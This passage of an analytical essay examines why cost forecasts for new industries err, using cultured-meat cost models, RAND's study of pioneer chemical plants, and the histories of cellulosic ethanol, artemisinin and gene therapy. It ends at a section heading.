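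Contamination affects cost more than it affects cell density. An animal cell in this model divides once a day, while a bacterium can divide every 20 minutes, or 72 times a day if nothing stops it. One bacterium can therefore ruin a batch, so Humbird budgets for sterile tanks and clean rooms to keep bacteria out. Vergeer's and Risner's teams assume food-grade plants instead. Dropping the clean rooms would cut the cost of equipment and buildings by about a quarter, saving nearly $3 a kilogram. But if the cheaper plant then lost one batch in ten, the rest would cost about 11% more, or nearly $4 a kilogram.

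### Measurements above the ceiling

Pasitka and colleagues grew chicken cells continuously for more than 20 days and harvested them several times. The cells reached a density of 130 million per millilitre, or 430 grams per litre, which is two thirds more than Humbird's ceiling. The medium had no animal ingredients and cost $0.63 a litre.

Dividing 430 grams by the number of cells gives about 3,300 picograms each, close to the 3,000 that Humbird assumed, so cell size doesn't explain the difference. Some of the weight may be liquid trapped between the cells. Species probably matters too, since GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* points out that bird cells tolerate ammonia better than the hamster cells that supplied much of his data. Still, a culture that runs for weeks above a supposed maximum is good evidence that the maximum is too low for some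 cells, though it is weaker evidence about large tanks, where carbon dioxide is harder to remove.

The team used these measurements to model a theoretical 50,000-litre facility and estimated a cost of $6.20 a pound, or about $13.70 a kilogram, which is within the price range of organic chicken. It is unclear whether that estimate is for pure cells or for a product that is half plant. The Unjournal's comparison, citing GFI, describes the $6 figure as the cost of a half-plant product. But the same page lists $13.75 a kilogram, or $6.24 a pound, as the cost of pure cells, so at least one of the labels is wrong.

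If the product is half plant, and the plant half costs $3 a kilogram, as The Unjournal assumes for such blends, the cells must cost about $24 a kilogram. That is more than the $22 in Humbird's hydrolysate case, so the two models would disagree mostly because they cost different units or products.

### Yearly output per litre of tank

Another model comes from Gourmey (2025), a French company developing a cultured alternative to foie gras, which announced that the consultancy Arthur D. Little had assessed its process and confirmed a production cost of €7 a kilogram. Plants of different sizes are easier to compare by annual output per litre of production tank. SciTechDaily reports an output of 2.14 million kilograms a year for Pasitka's plant.

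| Model | Tonnes a year | Litres of production tank | Kilograms per litre a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humbird, fed-batch | 6,800 | 480,000 | 14 |
| Humbird, perfusion | 6,900 | 192,000 | 36 |
| Pasitka and colleagues | 2,140 | 50,000 | 43 (21 if half plant) |
| Gourmey | 1,700 | 30,000 | 57 |

For continuous production, a short formula gives the last column:

> output per litre = share of the tank filled × cell density × growth rate × hours of operation

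Humbird's perfusion tanks are 80% full, hold 0.195 kilograms of cells per litre and run for 91% of the year, or about 7,970 hours. The cells grow by 2.9% an hour, which doubles them once a day. Multiplying these figures gives 36 kilograms per litre of tank a year. With Humbird's growth rate, filling and downtime, Gourmey's 57 kilograms would take a density of about 307 grams per litre, which is above his viscosity ceiling but below what Pasitka's team measured. Pasitka's 43 kilograms would take about 230 grams per litre, roughly half of what the team measured, so at the measured density the cells could grow more slowly and still produce that much.

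The fed-batch figure also depends on a demanding schedule. Each tank yields about 1.8 tonnes per batch, so making 6,800 tonnes a year requires about 160 batches per tank. That is one batch every little over two days, which leaves little time for cleaning.

### What drives the gap in cost

High output per litre doesn't guarantee a low cost. Humbird's perfusion tanks yield two and a half times as much per litre as his fed-batch tanks, but their cells cost $51 a kilogram instead of $37. The largest filters he could find serve tanks of no more than 2,000 litres, so the plant needs 96 tanks, and the investment doubles to $663 million. Each tank uses 20 filters a year at $16,000 each. The filters alone cost about $31 million a year, or $4.50 per kilogram of cells.

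Pasitka's model escapes this problem by perfusing larger tanks. The Unjournal lists three versions of the 50,000-litre plant, all with the same 14.6% capital charge that Humbird's interest rate and repayment period imply:

- 25 tanks of 2,000 litres give $22.27 a kilogram.
- Ten tanks of 5,000 litres give $15.03.
- Two tanks of 25,000 litres give $13.75.

The published figure of $6.20 a pound matches the version of the model with the largest tanks. One of the higher figures is more appropriate if you doubt that a filter can serve a 25,000-litre tank.

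The growth medium accounts for more of the gap than the tanks do. In *Cultivated meat*, an individual's cost model, pabloamc reads a chart in Pasitka's paper as showing $9.90 a kilogram for everything except medium, which leaves about $3.80 for medium. In Humbird's fed-batch plant, nutrients cost $22 a kilogram and everything else costs $15. On that reading, medium would account for nearly four fifths of the difference. At $0.63 a litre, $3.80 buys six litres, less than the 7.1 litres in the scenario where Risner and colleagues assume nearly every problem is solved. So the low total depends on cells needing little medium as well as on the medium being cheap.

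GFI objects mainly to Humbird's equipment costs. Engineers often estimate a plant's cost by multiplying the bare price of its equipment by an installation factor, which covers pipes, buildings, wiring and fees. GFI puts Humbird's factor at 6.6, while two groups it consulted suggested 3 to 5. Those lower factors would reduce his $328 million to between $149 million and $248 million, and cut the cost of a kilogram by $3 to $6. GFI also compares his $1.5 million for an installed 20,000-litre tank with $1 million in Risner's study. The published version of that study gives $778,000.

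In a separate *Statement addressing TEA analyses*, GFI argues that drug makers' equipment may be a poor guide to prices, because a company that sells a batch for $5 million will pay an extra million for a tank that might save one batch. That seems fair, as does GFI's point that drug makers spent decades breeding hamster cells to secrete proteins and treated the cells themselves as waste.

These two points don't close the gap, even together. With an installation factor of four and cheap hydrolysate, Humbird's plant would make cells for about $17.50 a kilogram, with most of the saving coming from the hydrolysate. At The Unjournal's May 2026 workshop, Swartz said medium would become quite cheap and that the open questions were productivity and capital. He expected $25 a kilogram in 2036. His GFI colleague Claire Bomkamp expected $60 and was less sure about capital costs than about ingredient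 costs. Since even specialists at an organisation that promotes the technology expect these costs, $13.70 is probably near the low end of what to expect within ten years.

### The quarrel over dollars per litre

In April 2025 Lever VC, a venture capital firm with stakes in several cultured meat companies, published a report claiming that "Humbird and peers have been proven spectacularly wrong". AgFunderNews covered the report in *The death of cultivated meat has been greatly exaggerated* and asked Humbird to respond. Lever VC's main claims were that many companies now paid $1 or less for a litre of medium, whereas Humbird's model implied $6.50; that several had reached 60 to 90 grams of cells per litre, whereas he had set a limit of 60; and that some were making cells for $10 to $15 a kilogram.

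Humbird replied that he had never given a figure of $6.50 and that he later calculated about $3. The lower figure fits his paper better, because at 110 grams per litre a kilogram of cells takes up about nine litres of culture, and $22 of nutrients spread over nine litres is about $2.40 a litre.

More importantly, he objected that a price per litre is meaningless without the number of litres needed per kilogram, or the concentration of the ingredients. Adding water to a medium lowers its price per litre. Clever Carnivore, a Lever VC portfolio company, says its medium costs $0.07 a litre. At that price, the medium for a kilogram of cells would cost $0.49 if it took seven litres, and $81 if it took the 1,157 litres in Risner's first scenario.

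AgFunderNews' *SuperMeat offers 'glimpse into a future where cultivated meat can be produced'* reports a cost projection by the Israeli company SuperMeat for 25,000-litre tanks, based on a 10-litre set-up. Even assuming medium at less than 50 cents a litre, the company projected a cost of $13.40 a pound with depreciation, or about $29.50 a kilogram.

Lever VC's claim about density needs a qualification, because the 60-gram limit applied to tanks supplied with air. Humbird's $37 estimate assumes tanks supplied with 90% oxygen and a density of 110 grams. Companies that reach 90 grams with air have exceeded his limit for air, but not the density he used to estimate cost.

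Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed* (2025), which makes Lever VC's case at greater length, also misreads Humbird's floor of $16 a kilogram by attributing it to expensive medium. His $16 already assumes an enormous scale of production where nutrients cost almost nothing, so cheaper medium can't push his plant's cost below it. A company that reports making cells for $10 a kilogram must have cheaper tanks, get more cells out of them, or leave some of the plant's cost out of its figure.

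Nick Cooney, Lever VC's managing partner, answered that his firm knew the litres per kilogram for most of the companies and that its comparisons were fair, but that confidentiality agreements covered the data. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Pasitka's $0.63 is better evidence that medium has become cheap, because the team published it in a peer-reviewed journal together with the cell density the medium supports. Lever VC gave no such evidence for total costs of $10 to $15.

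### Several favourable conditions at once

Vergeer and colleagues show how a low figure comes about, because they add their conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Cost per kg |
|---|---|
| Thrifty use of medium, at the lowest current prices | $150 |
| Growth factors at a thousandth of the price | $116 |
| Albumin and similar proteins: a fifth of the amount, at a hundredth of the price | $17.72 |
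| Investors who wait 30 years for their money instead of four | $8.04 |
| Production runs 25% shorter | $7.16 |
| Larger cells | $6.43 |

The last line is right only if all five conditions from growth factors onwards hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% each it would be 59%, and at 50% each 3%. The error of *combined optimistic inputs* is treating a combination of favourable values as if it were as likely as each value alone.

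The $150 starting point is also favourable. The same study puts the cost at $1,708 with average use of medium and average prices, and Dullaghan and Zhang note that the study doesn't explain why the later scenarios build on the lowest case.

Real conditions are seldom independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 17%. Cheap growth factors and cheap albumin both depend on microbes making proteins in bulk, so success with one makes the other more likely. Other conditions conflict. Vergeer and colleagues warn that a shorter run yields less mature cells, which could lower the product's value.

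CE Delft's first version, from February 2021, assumed four times as many cells per litre and also larger cells. Dullaghan and Zhang multiplied the two and found that the cells would fill the whole tank, which is impossible. They told CE Delft, which withdrew the density scenario in November 2021. By then, Just Food's *Cell-based meat could be cost competitive by 2030* had reported the lower result, $5.66 a kilogram. The correction also replaced the price of a farm-grade hydrolysate with that of a food-grade one, but it raised the lowest figure by only 77 cents, so nobody could have spotted the error from the total.

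The 30-year payback condition assumes investors who get their money back and earn nothing. Recovering $320 million in 30 equal yearly parts takes 3.3% of the investment a year, less than half of a year's interest at 7.5%. Vergeer and colleagues acknowledge that this means much lower returns than commercial investors require, and suggest that animal welfare motives or subsidies could justify it. If the payback time stays at four years, their figure is $13.40. With Humbird's 7.5% over ten years, it would be about $10.

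The cost could also rise far more than it could fall. The study finds no clear candidates for further large savings after the last step, so $6.43 is close to the lowest cost the model can produce. If albumin stayed expensive, the cost would be many times higher, because the albumin step removed $98. The expected cost is therefore far above $6.43, even if each condition is more likely than not to be met.

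A reader can run the same check on Gourmey's estimate of €7 a kilogram, which depends on "achievable and clearly defined process optimizations" that the announcement doesn't list. Gourmey gives an investment of just under €35 million and an output of 1,700 tonnes a year. At Humbird's rates for capital, maintenance and insurance, the plant would cost up to €4.90 a kilogram, which could leave about €2.10 for everything else. Gourmey puts its feed at €0.20 a litre. If a kilogram of cells takes seven litres, feed costs €1.40, leaving 70 cents for labour, power and filters, which cost $3 a kilogram in Humbird's fed-batch plant.

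## Compare the modelled plant with the first plant built

Nobody had built any of the plants in the cultured meat models when analysts estimated their costs. The chemical industry has had this problem for much longer, and RAND collected its records for the US Department of Energy, which needed to judge cost forecasts for synthetic fuels. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) compares the cost and output that owners expected from 44 plants with the actual figures.

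The plants were all in the United States or Canada and belonged to 34 companies, including Exxon, Dow and DuPont, which together made well over half of US chemical sales in 1978. Most of the plants made chemicals or refinery products, or processed minerals. They cost $175 million each on average, in 1980 dollars. The companies chose which plants to submit, but RAND asked them not to pick any solely because its cost or output had differed greatly from the plan. Nine of the plants used no new process steps, so the team could compare the others with them.

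### How much the estimates left out

Companies estimate a plant's cost several times, from rough figures during research to detailed ones when the engineering is finished. RAND had 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. It converted them to constant dollars and removed the effects of unexpected inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and owners' decisions to change the plant's size or products. These factors, which engineers often blame for overruns, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. The table shows the rest.

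| When the company made the estimate | Number of estimates | Average share of the final cost | Range engineers usually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 7 | 49% | 60–140% |
| Second stage | 18 | 62% | 70–130% |
| Third stage | 30 | 78% | 80–120% |
| Fourth stage | 27 | 83% | 90–110% |
| Detailed engineering complete | 24 | 93% | 95–105% |

Engineers expected their early estimates to be too high about as often as too low, but the average estimate was too low at all five stages, each time below the expected range.

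Merrow and his co-authors attribute most of this to missing information. An estimator can only price what is on the drawings, and early drawings omit things that nobody yet knows the plant will need. Designers may later find that impurities build up in a liquid the plant reuses, so they add a cleaning step. Or they may find that the mixture corrodes ordinary steel, so they order a more expensive alloy. Early estimates also tend to assume an ideal site, which the report calls the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome", and real sites cost more.

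The team then fitted an equation to the 106 estimates:

> estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.0030 × N − 0.021 × I − 0.011 × S + 0.0011 × C − 0.040 × V

N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology nobody has used commercially. I is how much trouble impurities caused during development, from 0 to 5, and S is the number of process steps. C is how complete the estimate is, from 0 to 100. V is how vague the project is, from 2 (engineering and site studies finished) to 8 (neither started). If the process is still in research and development, the last coefficient rises from 0.040 to 0.064.

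Suppose a hypothetical plant has half its cost in unproven technology, an impurity rating of 3, six steps, a completeness of 33 and a vagueness of 6. If the process is still in development, the equation gives a ratio of estimated to actual cost of 0.50, so a plant estimated at $100 million costs $200 million. Once the process has worked in a large demonstration, the ratio is 0.64 and the plant costs about $157 million. If the engineering and site studies are also finished, the ratio is 0.80 and the plant costs $125 million. The ratio reaches 1.0 only if the plant also has no unproven technology and no impurity problems, which is roughly the plant that an nth-plant model describes.

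### How much the plants produced

Financial plans usually assumed that a plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity. RAND had output figures for 43 plants in months 7 to 12 after start-up, when the early repairs should have been over. These plants averaged 72% of design capacity. Twenty-two ran below 85%, and about ten ran at half of capacity or less. Owners permanently lowered their expectations for many of those ten, and most reported losing money on them.

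Four things explained most of the differences:

> output, as a percentage of design = 85.8 − 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × B − 4.1 × W − 17.9 if the plant handles solids

B is the percentage of the heat and material balances that engineers took from earlier plants. Engineers use these calculations of the material and energy entering and leaving each step to size the equipment. If the first step is new, the figures for every later step may be guesses too. W is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble waste handling caused in development.

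Each new step lowered output by almost ten percentage points of capacity, whether the step was cheap or expensive, probably because one failed step can stop the whole line. The nine plants without new steps averaged 94% of capacity, and those with new steps averaged 66%. The 15 plants that took in or produced mainly solids averaged 49%, against 84% for the 28 that handled liquids and gases, and only two of the 15 reached 85%.

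Some things an investor might rely on made no measurable difference to how well a plant did. Larger plants did no better or worse than smaller ones, and newer plants did no better than older ones. The team also found no link between the type or size of a company's pilot plant and how well its commercial plant did, although many companies had not supplied the data.

When a plant produces less oil, it needs a higher price per barrel because its fixed costs are spread over fewer barrels. For a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale oil plant, RAND calculated that the required price was under $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85% of capacity for 20 years, and over $60 if it ran at 50%. Even a plant that ran at 30% for only the first three years and at 90% afterwards needed more than $50, because the lost income comes early, when it matters most to lenders.

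### How far to trust the RAND equations

The cost equation accounts for 83% of the variation between estimates, and the output equation for 90% of the variation between plants. Both figures probably overstate the equations' accuracy, because the team chose a few variables from a long list for how well they fitted these plants, then measured the fit on the same plants. The output equation is also only a line fitted to 43 points, and it gives 119% of capacity for a liquids plant with no new steps, no waste trouble and fully known balances.

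RAND's claim that planners can measure all its variables early is doubtful for two of them, the trouble with impurities and the trouble with waste. Company engineers rated these after the plants were running and they knew the results, and engineers whose plant had failed may have remembered more trouble. The number of new steps and the presence of solids don't have this problem, since anyone can read them off a diagram.

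The sample could also make first plants look better than they are. It contains only finished plants, so a project abandoned after repeated cost increases would not appear.

Later writers have repeated these results more than they have tested them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) states that actual costs were more than twice the initial estimates, without mentioning that only seven estimates support this. It also says 21 plants produced less than 75% of capacity, but RAND's table implies 19. *Technoeconomic analysis for near-term scale-up of bioprocesses* (2025), a review, noted that methods for costing first plants "have not been critically evaluated". For a biological process, the direction of the errors and the rough size of the output shortfall are therefore safer to use than the exact coefficients, which deserve little weight.

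One recent estimate is at least compatible with them. In Lux Research's *3 Common Technoeconomic Modeling Mistakes in Biomanufacturing*, an interviewee from a commercial manufacturer guessed that costs could be 25% higher in a plant's first year. The invented $100 million plant from the start makes a kilogram for $4 at full output, and half of that is fixed cost. At 66% of capacity, the RAND average for plants with new steps, a kilogram costs $5.03, or 26% more. If construction also runs over budget, the gap is wider.

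An analyst who leaves all this out makes the error of *mature-plant assumption*, which means costing a first plant as if many like it had already been built. The nth-plant method is legitimate for estimating what the technology might cost one day. But the 2025 review warns that companies and investors now use these models for much earlier decisions, for which it calls the method inadequate. The error is easy to miss because an nth-plant model looks as detailed as an estimate for a first plant and may use the same equipment list.

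### Believer Meats

A cultured meat factory in North Carolina came close to being a direct test of this. Yaakov Nahmias, the senior author of the model that put chicken cells at $6.20 a pound, had founded Believer Meats, which built a 200,000-square-foot factory in Wilson County. The company called it the world's only large-scale cultured meat site, with a capacity of at least 12,000 tonnes a year. In October 2025 Believer became the fifth company with permission to sell cultured meat in the United States. Within weeks Gray Construction sued it over an alleged $34 million in unpaid bills. Green Queen's *Cultivated Meat Startup Believer Meats Shuts Down After USDA Approval* reports that Believer closed in December, about a week after the lawsuit.

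Believer gave no reason for closing. Neither Green Queen nor Wrobel's *Israeli-founded lab-grown meat startup Believer shuts down as funds dry up* reports how much chicken the plant made or what a kilogram cost. The closure therefore can't show that the estimate of $6.20 a pound was wrong. A plant can run out of money before it produces enough to reach its projected unit cost, and funding for the whole sector had shrunk by then.

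The public figures give a rough upper limit on the cost of the building and equipment. Believer had raised $390 million. If it had no other funds and spent all of that on the plant, plus the $34 million it allegedly owed, the plant cost $424 million, or about $35 for each kilogram of yearly capacity. At Humbird's rates for capital, maintenance and insurance, that is about $8.30 a kilogram at full output. The true figure would be lower, because some of the money paid for research and salaries. So the construction cost alone didn't rule out cheap chicken. But at a quarter of capacity, the limit rises to $33 a kilogram, not counting growth medium.

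Two doubts remain about the 12,000 tonnes. First, Believer mixed its cells with plant ingredients, so a tonne of product contained less than a tonne of cells. Second, in the published model, 50,000 litres of tanks produce 2,140 tonnes a year. At that rate, 12,000 tonnes would require about 280,000 litres, or 140,000 if half the product were plant ingredients. The largest cultured meat plant GFI could name a few weeks after the closure had 35,000 litres.

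There is weak evidence that costs ran above plan. Tammy Meiron, the chief technology officer of an Israeli food technology incubator, told Wrobel that there was "a realization" that it would currently cost more than Believer had planned. She was an outsider and described part of her account as an assumption. Believer's backers, including the meat company Tyson, presumably knew more, and Believer still closed with a finished plant and permission to sell. If the plant had been making chicken at close to $13.70 a kilogram, it should have been easier to find a buyer or a lender. The closure is some evidence against the model, but a year of production records would be a much better test.

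### Parima's duck

Seven months after Believer closed, Parima, the French company formed when Gourmey and Vital Meat merged, announced that it had grown duck cells in a 22,000-litre production line in Sydney. The line belongs to Vow, an Australian company that sells cultured quail. Green Queen's *Parima Validates Cost-Effective Commercial Cultivated Meat Production with Vow Partnership* describes a single run on the scale of tonnes, and Biofuels Digest's *Meating the moment* (2026) reports "multi-metric tons".

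The claim is plausible. The consultancy Arthur D. Little says companies have reached densities of 55 to 100 grams of cells per litre. At those densities, a full 22,000-litre tank holds 1.2 to 2.2 tonnes. Getting two tonnes from one filling would require about 91 grams per litre, near the top of that range, though the operators may have harvested the tank more than once.

The production tanks in Humbird's modelled plant held 20,000 litres, and many critics doubted that anyone could run food-grade tanks of that size without contamination or a loss of yield. Parima says that on its first attempt at 22,000 litres, its cells did as well as in smaller tanks. If so, one of the largest technical risks in the models is smaller than it looked in 2021.

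One good run isn't enough to predict yearly output, though. Humbird's modelled tanks must each complete about 160 batches a year. At two tonnes a run, Vow's line would make about 320 tonnes a year on that schedule, or about 100 tonnes with one run a week. Nobody has published how many runs the line completes or how many fail.

The cost claims are harder to use. Parima says the run cost 99% less than its earlier ones but does not say what those cost, so the claim would fit a fall from €4,000 a kilogram to €40 or from €40,000 to €400. Arthur D. Little estimates that a finished product costs in the low €40s a kilogram in 2026 and could reach roughly €10 by the end of the decade. The firm had earlier estimated that Gourmey's process would cost €7 a kilogram in a plant making 1,700 tonnes a year. Its 2026 estimate is about six times that figure, which shows how far below current costs an estimate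 that assumes a mature plant can be.

### Mosa Meat's €2.50 burger

Mosa Meat makes the most dramatic claim. Its *Securing €15M and Cracking the Cost Code* reports a 99.999% cut, which would bring the €250,000 burger down to €2.50. The company probably rounded the percentage, so anything from about €1.25 to €3.75 would fit. It did not state a cost per burger, only that burgers were now at "a price point ready for restaurant menus".

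The cost of a burger can fall a hundred-thousandfold while the cost of cultured cells falls much less, because the recipe can change. If the patty still weighed five ounces and were all cultured beef, €2.50 would mean €17.60 a kilogram. But the 2013 patty was made of muscle cells without fat, whereas the burger that Mosa Meat now plans to sell mixes cultured beef fat with plant protein. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the burger is cultured fat and that the plant part costs €3 a kilogram. The plant part then costs 34 cents, which leaves €2.16 for 28 grams of fat, or about €76 a kilogram. If half the burger were cultured, the fat would cost about €32 a kilogram.

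This is the most common form of the *changed unit or product* error, in which the product is still called a "burger" but its contents have changed. Parima's duck has a milder version. Its cells grow loose in the liquid and never mature into tissue, which removes an expensive step that the early burgers needed. Dropping that step is sensible engineering, and a company may well be able to sell the result, but part of the fall in cost since 2013 came from making something easier. A fair comparison uses the cost per kilogram of the same kind of wet cells in both years.

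The recent figures differ a good deal in what supports them:

| Figure | Given by | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of duck from one run in a 22,000-litre line | Parima and Vow | The companies' own measurement |
| 55–100 grams of cells per litre | Arthur D. Little | Reported as achieved, without the underlying data |
| Cost 99% lower than earlier runs | Parima | Announced, with no starting cost |
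| Low €40s a kilogram in 2026 | Arthur D. Little | Modelled |
| About €10 a kilogram by 2030 | Arthur D. Little | Forecast that depends on larger volumes |
| Cost 99.999% lower than in 2013 | Mosa Meat | Announced in December 2025, with no recipe or cost per burger |

The only measurements concern how much the tanks hold and how well the cells grow. No company has published a unit cost from the accounts of a working plant.

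### Cellulosic ethanol

Cellulosic ethanol, which NREL costed at $2.15 a gallon, has a long enough history to show how such a forecast can turn out. It is made from stalks, straw and wood, whose sugars are much harder to extract than those in the corn starch used for ordinary ethanol.

In 2007 the US Congress set a target of 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel for 2022. The target was a maximum tied to the capacity that companies actually built, not a simple order to produce the fuel (Alt Energy Stocks, *Earth to Cellulosic Ethanol*). According to the trade association BIO, lawmakers and industry expected a guaranteed market, together with grants, loans and tax breaks, to bring the fuels to market sooner. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's forecast was even higher, at 100 million gallons in 2008, 14.6 billion in 2015 and 173 billion in 2030 (Rapier 2016, *Cellulosic Ethanol Falls A Few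 Billion Gallons Short*).

The cost target also roughly doubled, and its date slipped by two years. An earlier NREL design used a Department of Energy goal of $1.07 a gallon for 2010, while NREL's 2011 design gave $2.15 for 2012. Some of that rise was inflation. Both figures depended on research targets that nobody had yet met in a commercial plant.

The RAND averages give a rough idea of what a gallon from a first plant might have cost. NREL's $2.15 a gallon consists of a 91-cent capital charge, 17.5 cents of fixed costs and $1.065 of other costs. If NREL's construction estimate covered only 62% of the final cost, the average for RAND's second-stage estimates, and output were 49% of design, the average for its solids plants, the capital charge would rise to $3.00 a gallon and fixed costs to 36 cents. With the same recipe and stover price, the total would be about $4.40. This figure is for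 the early years and would fall if the plant's output improved.

Three large US plants opened, or were close to opening, in 2014. That June, DuPont's Ken Hill told an industry conference that "cellulosic ethanol is today" (Fletcher 2014, *POET-DSM, DuPont, Abengoa begin commissioning cellulosic plants*). The journalists Erica Gies and David Shaffer reported the plants' construction costs and capacities. The last column below shows what NREL's nth plant would cost per gallon of yearly capacity if scaled to the size of each plant, using the engineers' rule of thumb that a plant's cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6.

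| Plant | Construction cost | Gallons a year, planned | Cost per gallon of capacity | NREL design at that size (2007 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET-DSM, Iowa | $275 million | 20 million | $13.75 | $10.80 |
| Abengoa, Kansas | $500 million (Gies) or $300 million (Shaffer) | 25 million | $20 or $12 | $9.90 |
| DuPont, Iowa | More than $200 million | 30 million | More than $6.70 | $9.20 |

Construction costs did not always far exceed the forecasts. DuPont's may have been below the modelled cost, though its plant was unfinished when Shaffer wrote. POET, an ethanol producer that built its plant with the Dutch company DSM, had planned to spend about $250 million on a plant with an output of 25 million gallons and to produce at $2.35 a gallon, according to Advanced Biofuels USA's *Chain, Chain, Chain*. It overspent by only 10%, although Gies reports a smaller planned output. Applying the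 RAND averages for early estimates would have overstated POET's construction cost.

The three plants had a planned capacity of roughly 75 million gallons a year, but the whole United States produced only about 10 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol in the best years. Bales of stalks brought in soil and stones, which wore out and blocked the equipment at the front of the process. RAND had described such problems with solids more than 30 years earlier. At NREL's capital charge of 13.1%, POET-DSM's plant had to earn $36 million a year for its owners, which is $1.80 a gallon at 20 million gallons a year and $7.20 at 5 million.

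Abengoa stopped production at the end of 2015, and its US business went into bankruptcy in 2016. DuPont put its plant up for sale in 2017, and the German company Verbio bought it and converted it to make gas. POET and DSM paused commercial production in 2019 and blamed the government's handling of the fuel mandate. Oil prices, which halved within months of the 2014 openings, and DuPont's merger with Dow also contributed. Bad engineering can't explain all the closures, but a plant at full output would have had a better chance of surviving cheap oil.

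While the plants were new, Lux Research's *Raizen Has Lowest Price as Cellulosic Ethanol Hinges on Feedstock Cost* modelled the price that six commercial plants around the world would need. Abengoa's needed the highest, $4.55 a gallon, and Raízen's in Brazil needed the lowest, $2.17. Raízen uses the fibre left over from its own sugar cane, and it went on to build more plants. A low figure was therefore possible somewhere, but it was a poor guide to what a first plant in Kansas would cost.

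For 2022, the US government required about 0.63 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel, or 4% of the original 16 billion. Even that figure makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because almost none of the fuel was ethanol. In 2014 regulators had decided to count gas from landfills and manure as cellulosic fuel, converting it into gallons of ethanol with the same energy. A chart of "cellulosic biofuel" therefore shows steady growth during the years when the ethanol plants closed.

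### Artemisinin from yeast

Artemisinin is a malaria drug extracted from farmed sweet wormwood. Its price used to swing widely as growers planted too little and then too much, falling from more than $1,000 a kilogram in the mid-2000s to under $200 a couple of years later. To make the supply cheaper and steadier, Jay Keasling's laboratory at Berkeley and the company Amyris used Gates Foundation money to engineer yeast that turns sugar into artemisinic acid, which chemists can convert into the drug.

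The science went well, and the yeast eventually made 25 grams of the acid per litre. In 2013 the French drug maker Sanofi started large-scale production at Garessio in Italy, with capacity for a substantial share of world demand. The plant worked, unlike the ethanol plants. Sanofi offered the drug on what it called a no-profit, no-loss basis, at about $350 to $400 a kilogram.

That price would have been a bargain in 2005, but by the time the factory was running, farmers had expanded production again and the plant-derived drug cost less than $250. Drug makers had no reason to pay at least $100 more for a chemically identical ingredient. Sanofi made none of its version in 2015, then sold the Garessio factory to Huvepharma, a Bulgarian company.

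## Separate cost, price and number of buyers: gene therapy

Sanofi's factory worked, but drug makers could buy the same chemical from farmers for less. Gene therapy companies seldom face a cheaper copy of their product, and they charge many times what a dose costs to make. Several have still failed because too few patients received the treatment. A forecast in this field therefore needs separate numbers for the unit cost of a dose, the price, and the number of buyers, because an analyst can get one right and miss badly on the others.

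Gene therapy covers two kinds of product. Some companies deliver a gene with a virus, and one tank of virus can supply many people. Others take cells from a patient, alter their genes in a laboratory and return them to the patient. In CAR-T therapy for blood cancer, for example, technicians alter the patient's immune cells so that they attack the cancer.

### What forecasters expected

In September 1990 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency the first approved gene therapy. Researchers and newspapers were soon predicting cures for cystic fibrosis and cancer. By the middle of the decade NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and in December 1995 a panel under the geneticists Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reviewed the results. The panel concluded that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to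 patients and criticised researchers and their sponsors for overselling their work. Few of the early promises named a date or a number, so nobody can score them as Dullaghan scored predictions for cultured meat. But US regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, when they cleared Luxturna for a rare form of blindness.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a forecast that is easier to check. In January 2019 its leaders predicted that by 2025 it would be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year, BioProcess International's *Cell and gene therapies FDA expects 10 to 20 approvals per year* reported. They based the forecast on the treatments then in development and the usual success rates. Only 16 such products had been approved at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gene Therapy Drug Approval to Skyrocket by 2025, FDA Says* (2019).

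The best year before the deadline was probably 2024, with eight new products according to Marden and Cho (2025) in *Cell & Gene Therapies*. FDA's *2025 Biological License Application Approvals* lists five for the target year, or six with a nerve graft, and one of the five is a new version of an older drug for spinal muscular atrophy. Five is half of the agency's lower figure. The pace in 2026 has been similar. FDA's *2026 Biological License Application Approvals* listed two by late May, BioCentury's *FDA's June approvals included a Treg cell therapy* (2026) adds one, and the agency announced two more in press releases in August and September, for a total of five.

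BioPharm International's *Cell and Gene Therapies Gain Streamlined FDA Oversight* misquoted the forecast as 10 to 20 new products by 2025, leaving out "a year". That version came true, as the FDA approved 13 in 2023 and 2024 alone, according to figures in Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA regenerative medicine approvals show growing momentum*. This is another *changed unit or product* error, and it makes a missed forecast look correct.

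Wong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Financial Impact of Gene Therapy in the U.S.*, forecast patients and spending as well as approvals. They started from 109 late-stage trials covering 57 diseases and ran a million simulations of which trials would succeed, when, how many Americans would receive each treatment, and at what price. In the simulations, an average of 18 therapies won approval by 2034. The forecast number of patients rose from 16,244 in 2020 to a peak of 94,696 in 2025, and forecast spending rose from $5.15 billion to a peak of $25.3 billion in 2026.

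Approvals have kept up with that forecast. Pelc, Rahimian and colleagues counted 27 gene therapies with US approval at the start of 2026, more than 20 of them approved after 2019 (*Price Analysis of Gene Therapies Authorized by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*). The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Wong's team counted diseases with at least one therapy, and several of the 27 treat the same blood cancers. Still, a lack of approved products can't explain a shortfall in patients.

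Patient numbers are harder to check. Wong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States*, the journal version of the forecast, found no systematic public counts because the companies do not disclose them. Sales give an upper limit on the number of patients. The eight best-selling gene therapies, six of them CAR-T, took in roughly $6.5 billion worldwide in 2024, according to their makers. Sales would have to almost quadruple by 2026 to reach the forecast of $25.3 billion, which is for the United States alone. The lowest list price that Pelc and colleagues found was about $253,000. At that price, $6.5 billion would have paid for about 26,000 patients worldwide in 2024, while the forecast for 2025 was almost 95,000 patients in the United States.

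### Where the missing patients went

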